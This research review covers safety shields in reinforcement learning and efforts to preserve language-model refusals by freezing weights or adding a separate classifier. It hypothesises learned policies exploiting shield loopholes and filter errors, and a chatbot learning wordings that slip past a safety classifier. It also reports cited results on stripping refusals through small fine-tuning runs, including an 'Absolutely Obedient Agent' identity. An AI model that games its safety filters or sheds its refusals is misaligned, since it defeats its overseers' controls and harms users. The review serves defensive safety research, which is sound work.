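Some risks can't be ruled out, so engineers also build shields that only limit the probability of harm. The usual kind permits an action if the agent could still keep the risk within the limit by acting as safely as possible afterwards. Suppose the limit is 10% over four steps, and one tempting action carries a risk of 8% each time, while the alternative carries none. The shield permits the tempting action on the first step, since three safe steps could follow. It applies the same test on each later step without counting the risk already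 taken, so it permits the action all four times. An agent that takes it each time runs a total risk of about 28%.

A policy trained on reward would readily learn to exploit this loophole if the risky action brought a high reward. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges the problem, and *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) proposes shields that take the agent's history into account and do guarantee the limit if the model is correct.

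The review also describes shields that relax their risk limit as the agent becomes more proficient. The gate then depends partly on experience again, which creates the same risk as for the mouse that had not yet met a hawk.

### Filters that learn

An exact shield can be too hard to compute for a complex robot, so some recent designs learn an approximate one. *Bresa* (2025) gives a robot a reflex that interrupts its movements when a learned estimate of risk predicts danger. In *FAITH* (2026), the policy trains through a safety filter and its reward has no safety term, so all the caution has to come from the filter. The filter also learns, using stored experience that includes earlier unsafe moments so that it doesn't forget them. Even if engineers froze such a filter after training, Oh and colleagues' proof would not apply to it unless it was perfect. Freezing would also preserve the filter's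 mistakes, and a policy that kept learning could find them.

In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots use the same filter in training and at work, and their policies learn tactics that avoid unnecessary interventions. The paper calls this cooperating with the filter. It is useful because a robot that constantly triggers its filter performs badly. But a policy that had learned to exploit the filter's mistakes would also trigger fewer interventions, so engineers would have to measure the harm independently of the filter to tell cooperation from exploitation.

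## Freezing the safety-related parts of a language model

A shield for a water tank is a separate program, so engineers can hold it fixed without touching the part of the system that learns. A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, has no such separate part. Developers first train it to predict text, then to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The second stage adjusts the same weights, or parameters, that hold the model's grammar and general knowledge. Most of the models below have several billion weights. In Byrnes's terms, the whole model is a learning subsystem, and its aversion to harmful requests is learned.

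The second stage seems to add mainly the refusal. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested three models that had been through only the first stage. A simple detector applied to their internal states scored a random harmful request above a random harmless one 91–94% of the time, compared with 95–98% for the finished versions. A detector using only word counts reached about 84%, so some of the separation comes from vocabulary. Still, the models' internal states largely distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones before anyone had trained the models to refuse.

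Language models can also easily lose their tendency to refuse harmful requests. Companies often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it a little further on data for their own task. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with two versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that gave no unsafe answers on a test of harmful requests. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, one version gave unsafe answers to 60% of the requests and the other to 86%. After the same fine-tuning, a version trained to answer science questions fell only from 91% to 77% correct.

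An obvious remedy is to find the weights responsible for refusal and freeze them, so that further training can't change them. This would create a fixed module inside a finished model, though only its parameters would be fixed.

### Finding the parts that matter for refusal

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, gave every weight *w* in Llama-2-chat models a score,

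|*w* · ∂*L*/∂*w*|

where *L* is the model's error on a set of examples. The score estimates how much the error would change if the weight were zero. They calculated it once for refusals of harmful requests and once for ordinary instructions, then kept the weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary instructions.

These weights made up about 3% of the model. Setting them to zero raised the share of harmful requests the model failed to refuse from 0 to over 90%, while its average accuracy on six ordinary tests fell from 58% but stayed above 50%. When the researchers removed the top-scoring weights for refusal without sparing those needed for ordinary tasks, accuracy fell to about 35%, evidently because many of the weights that matter for refusing also matter for ordinary tasks.

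Other researchers look for whole layers that are related to safety. Layers are the successive stages through which the network processes text. In *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) strengthened or weakened one layer at a time by 10% or 20%, and counted how often the model refused harmless questions that sounded dangerous. In Llama 3, changing layer 13 had the largest effect.

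To locate the relevant layers, Lee and colleagues ran a model and a copy that had lost its refusals on the same text, then replaced the copy's internal state at one layer with the original's. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, this restored most refusals when done at layer 15 or any later layer.

All these methods find parts of the model that currently affect refusal. Freezing those parts might not preserve refusal, because further training could remove it by changing other parts.

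### How much further training a freeze withstands

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it the identity of an "Absolutely Obedient Agent". The model then complied with 99.80% of harmful requests. Freezing the lowest three of its 32 layers during this training reduced compliance to 79.61%, and freezing the lowest six reduced it to 1.15%.

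Zheng and colleagues chose to freeze the lowest layers because of their theory about forgetting. In their experiments, a model that seemed to have forgotten an old task often still had the knowledge but no longer applied it, largely because of changes in the lowest layers. Refusal fits this theory, since training the unfrozen model on ten refusals raised its safety score from 0% back to about 99%. But they state that they do not propose freezing as a defence against attacks.

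Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on different numbers of harmless examples, as few as ten, while freezing the weights that scored highest for safety. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model then failed to refuse.

| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
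| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing two-thirds of the weights more than halved the damage from ten examples but hardly reduced the damage from 100.

Lee and colleagues found a similar limit when they froze whole layers. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, keeping the lowest 18 layers frozen. After five such examples, the model still refused almost as often as before. Freezing the layers still preserved refusals after ten examples, but no longer did by 25. After 100, the model refused at most 1% of harmful requests, compared with 92–96% originally.

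Five other models also refused almost nothing after training on 100 examples, even though each was frozen up to the depth that the repair method had identified. An earlier study proposed freezing particular middle layers and reported good results, but with other kinds of training data. When Lee and colleagues froze those layers in four models and trained them on harmful examples, refusal rates ended between 0% and 19%, no better than when they froze the same number of layers elsewhere.

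So the 1.15% figure is probably real, but it comes from the range in which freezing tends to work. The studies used different models and data, so ten examples isn't a general threshold. Zheng and colleagues did not report how 100 examples would have affected their model.

Freezing preserved some safe behavior even after refusals had disappeared. Lee and colleagues also had a separate program judge whether each answer was unsafe. Across the six models, the share of answers that contained no standard refusal but were still judged safe rose from 7% without the freeze to 30% with it. Many of these answers repeated the request and then said it was illegal or unethical. In OLMo-2-13B, freezing reduced the share of unsafe answers from about 90% to between 23% and 63%, depending on the training run.

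The freeze could therefore help a company that fine-tunes models on customers' data, which may include a few harmful examples by accident. When 5 of 100 fine-tuning examples were harmful, the frozen Llama model still refused 74–92% of harmful requests and learned its new task. When 15 were harmful, it refused only 8–14%. Lee and colleagues conclude that someone deliberately trying to remove a model's refusals can get around such a freeze.

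### Whether safety has a part of its own

Freezing would work best if safety occupied a part of the model that other learning didn't need. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such a part in five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted each model's weights before safety training from its weights afterwards. Their candidate was the main directions of this difference, where a direction is a pattern of simultaneous change in many weights.

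These directions affected harmful and useful training in the same way, which suggests they are not specific to safety. When the researchers kept only the part of an update that lay along them, training on maths improved the model's maths more than an equally large update along random directions would have. Training on harmful answers likewise made the model more harmful. Any change along these directions seems to have a large effect.

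In a second experiment, harmful examples made up 20% of the maths training data. Removing the candidate directions from the resulting update made the model less harmful but also worse at maths. Ponkshe and colleagues then compared the weight changes caused by useful, harmful and safety training. If one part of the model governed safety, harmful and safety training should have changed the most similar directions, but they were not the most similar pair in any model.

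They also report that harmful and harmless requests activate overlapping internal states. This is compatible with the detector of Lee and colleagues, which told such requests apart quite well, because two sets of states can share most of their main directions and still differ along one that a detector can use. Harm recognition may therefore be easier to separate from the rest of the model than the weights that make it refuse. The results rule out only safety-related parts that straight directions can describe, so safety might still be separable in some more complicated way.

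Kim, Won and colleagues (October 2026) accept in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* that safety is spread over many weights, and they try to concentrate it before freezing it. Suppose a layer computes *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, with *w*₁ = 3 and *w*₂ = 1, and harmful requests always produce the inputs *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 1. The output is then 4, which causes later layers to produce a refusal. Freezing only *w*₁ doesn't protect this output, because training could still change *w*₂ to −3, which would make the output 0.

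The engineer could instead describe the two weights by their sum and difference, and freeze the sum at 4. Training can then reverse the difference, making the weights 1 and 3, but harmful requests will still produce 4. Kim and colleagues do this on a large scale. They record the inputs to each layer while the model processes refusals, rewrite the weights in terms of the main directions of those inputs, and freeze the 10% of the new coefficients that matter most for refusing.

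After a Llama-2-7B model trained for safety was fine-tuned on a new task without any freezing, attacks succeeded 53.84% of the time, on average across plain harmful requests and three kinds of disguised ones. Freezing 10%, 30% and 50% of the original weights reduced this to 33.95%, 21.44% and 18.43%. Freezing 10% in the new coordinates reduced it to 14.67%.

The next table compares methods on two finished models after fine-tuning on maths problems. SN-Tune is an earlier method that freezes the neurons it identifies as important for safety.

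| Method | Llama-2-7B: attacks succeeding | Llama-2-7B: maths correct | Llama-3.1-8B: attacks succeeding | Llama-3.1-8B: maths correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 20.78% | 41.17% | 9.28% | 12.12% |
| SN-Tune | 27.18% | 38.99% | 54.35% | 13.62% |
| New coordinates, 10% frozen | 6.90% | 38.99% | 5.62% | 13.70% |

Freezing the supposed safety neurons, as SN-Tune does, left both models less safe than freezing nothing. Kim and colleagues set the learning rate separately for each method, which might account for part of the gap. SN-Tune froze at most 1% of the weights, but that can't fully explain its poor result, since freezing 1% in the new coordinates worked about as well as freezing 10%.

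The new coordinates may matter less than they appear to in the headline comparison. When Kim and colleagues used the same rule to choose which of Llama-2-7B's original weights to freeze, 9.17% of attacks succeeded and the model answered 40.41% of the maths problems correctly. Most of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning came from choosing the weights well. Changing coordinates lowered the attack rate by about two more percentage points and maths accuracy by a little over one.

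The new coordinates also did not fully isolate safety, as Kim and colleagues accept. The frozen part covered 53% of the model's internal activity on new safety examples, but also 36% of its activity on maths. In the original coordinates, the figures were 32% and 29%. The main tests also used harmless training data, so they do not show whether the freeze would work against training on 100 harmful examples.

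Two other methods use freezing for different purposes. *NeST* (2026) trains only the safety-related neurons and freezes everything else, which lets developers repair a model's refusals without disturbing its other abilities. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) freezes the safety neurons and gradually removes them, starting with the most important, so that further training builds refusal into more of the model. Spreading refusal beyond a few neurons is nearly the opposite of putting an aversion into one compact module.

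### Why frozen weights may not be enough

As with the smoke alarm, a likely explanation for these failures is that the frozen weights still work, but training the rest of the model changes their inputs or how the model uses their output. The example with two weights shows how a change in inputs can cause a failure. Freezing the sum of the weights at 4 protects the output only while harmful requests produce the inputs 1 and 1. If training changes an earlier layer so that these requests produce 1 and 0, the output becomes *w*₁ alone, which may have moved from 3 to 1.

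Lee and colleagues provide good evidence for the second possibility. They froze Llama-3.1-8B from the bottom up, with no trainable layers before the frozen ones, so a given request produced the same state at the top of the frozen layers as in the original model. But the model had stopped refusing, so the later layers must have been responding differently to that state. When Lee and colleagues repeated their repair test, the layer at which the original model's state restored refusal had moved from 15 to 27 or 28. Freezing only the lowest six layers left it at 15.

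Guo and colleagues followed the refusal signal through a model that had lost its refusals, without freezing any part of it. At each layer they calculated which words the model would favour if it had to answer from that layer. Refusal words still gained strength through the middle and later layers, but compliance words gained strength earlier and ended up ahead. Ten safety examples were enough to bring unsafe answers back to 0%. In one version of the model, starting each answer with an apology cut unsafe answers from 60% to 2%.

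They also found that copying the original model's state at the final layer restored 96.9% of its preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the final layer's state almost completely determines the next word.

The evidence that changed inputs matter is less direct. Lee and colleagues trained a detector of harmful requests on the original models' internal states, kept it fixed, and applied it to the models after harmful fine-tuning. The detector still tended to score harmful requests above harmless ones, but changes in the models' internal states had shifted the scores overall. With the original cut-off, its accuracy was at most 60% in 49 of 72 tests, where guessing would give 50%. Adjusting the cut-off recovered some of the lost accuracy.

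Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may create new pathways that bypass the frozen weights. This could happen alongside the other changes, and experiments could tell them apart. Researchers could take a model that stopped refusing despite its frozen safety weights, and give those weights the inputs they would have received in the original model. If the refusals came back, changed inputs had caused the loss. Researchers could also strengthen the frozen weights' output. If this restored refusals, the later layers were still using the signal, but something else was outweighing it. If a model stopped refusing even though the inputs were unchanged and the later layers responded to the frozen weights as before, the other changes could not explain the loss, and a bypass would be the better explanation.

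### A classifier beside the model

Developers can avoid having to separate safety from the rest of a model by using a second model. Llama Guard 3, for example, is a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to classify content as safe or unsafe. It has its own weights, so fine-tuning the chatbot does not change it. Ordinary code can then withhold any answer that the classifier marks as unsafe. In the frozen models, the later layers learned to disregard the frozen parts. The chatbot cannot learn to disregard the classifier in this way, because there is no trainable layer between the classifier's output and the code that withholds the answer.

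Lee and colleagues' results show the benefit, although they used Llama Guard 3 only to judge answers. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B refused nothing, but the classifier still marked 94–98% of its answers as unsafe. If the classifier had been guarding the chatbot, it would have blocked those answers. The figures don't show how many harmful answers it missed, because the classifier itself decided which answers counted as unsafe. The training also didn't reward the chatbot for getting answers past the classifier. If developers did reward that, a chatbot might learn wordings that the classifier doesn't recognise, much as the delivery robot learned to cross the railway at night.

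A classifier that receives only one answer at a time also can't detect a harmful project spread over many conversations, or predict what someone will do with a harmless-looking reply.

Li and colleagues describe a similar limit of using classifiers to screen training data. Standard filters such as Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service look for openly harmful text, but harmless text can also weaken refusals. Li and colleagues selected 1,000 examples from an ordinary instruction set that they predicted would do this. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on them raised the success rate of harmful requests from 3.5% to 39%, while fine-tuning on 1,000 random examples raised it to 18.5%. The danger came from how the examples changed the model's weights, which a classifier cannot observe by reading the text.

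To find these examples, Li and colleagues took the chatbot's internal states at the layer most sensitive to safety and compared the states produced by each example with those produced by refusals and by harmful answers. This method catches examples that a text filter would pass, but it makes the classifier less independent of the chatbot, since further training can change the states the classifier relies on. A classifier that reads only text can keep working when developers retrain or replace the chatbot.

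The classifier still offers protection only if someone runs it. A company that offers a chatbot from its own computers can send every answer through the classifier, but people who download a model's weights can run the model without it.
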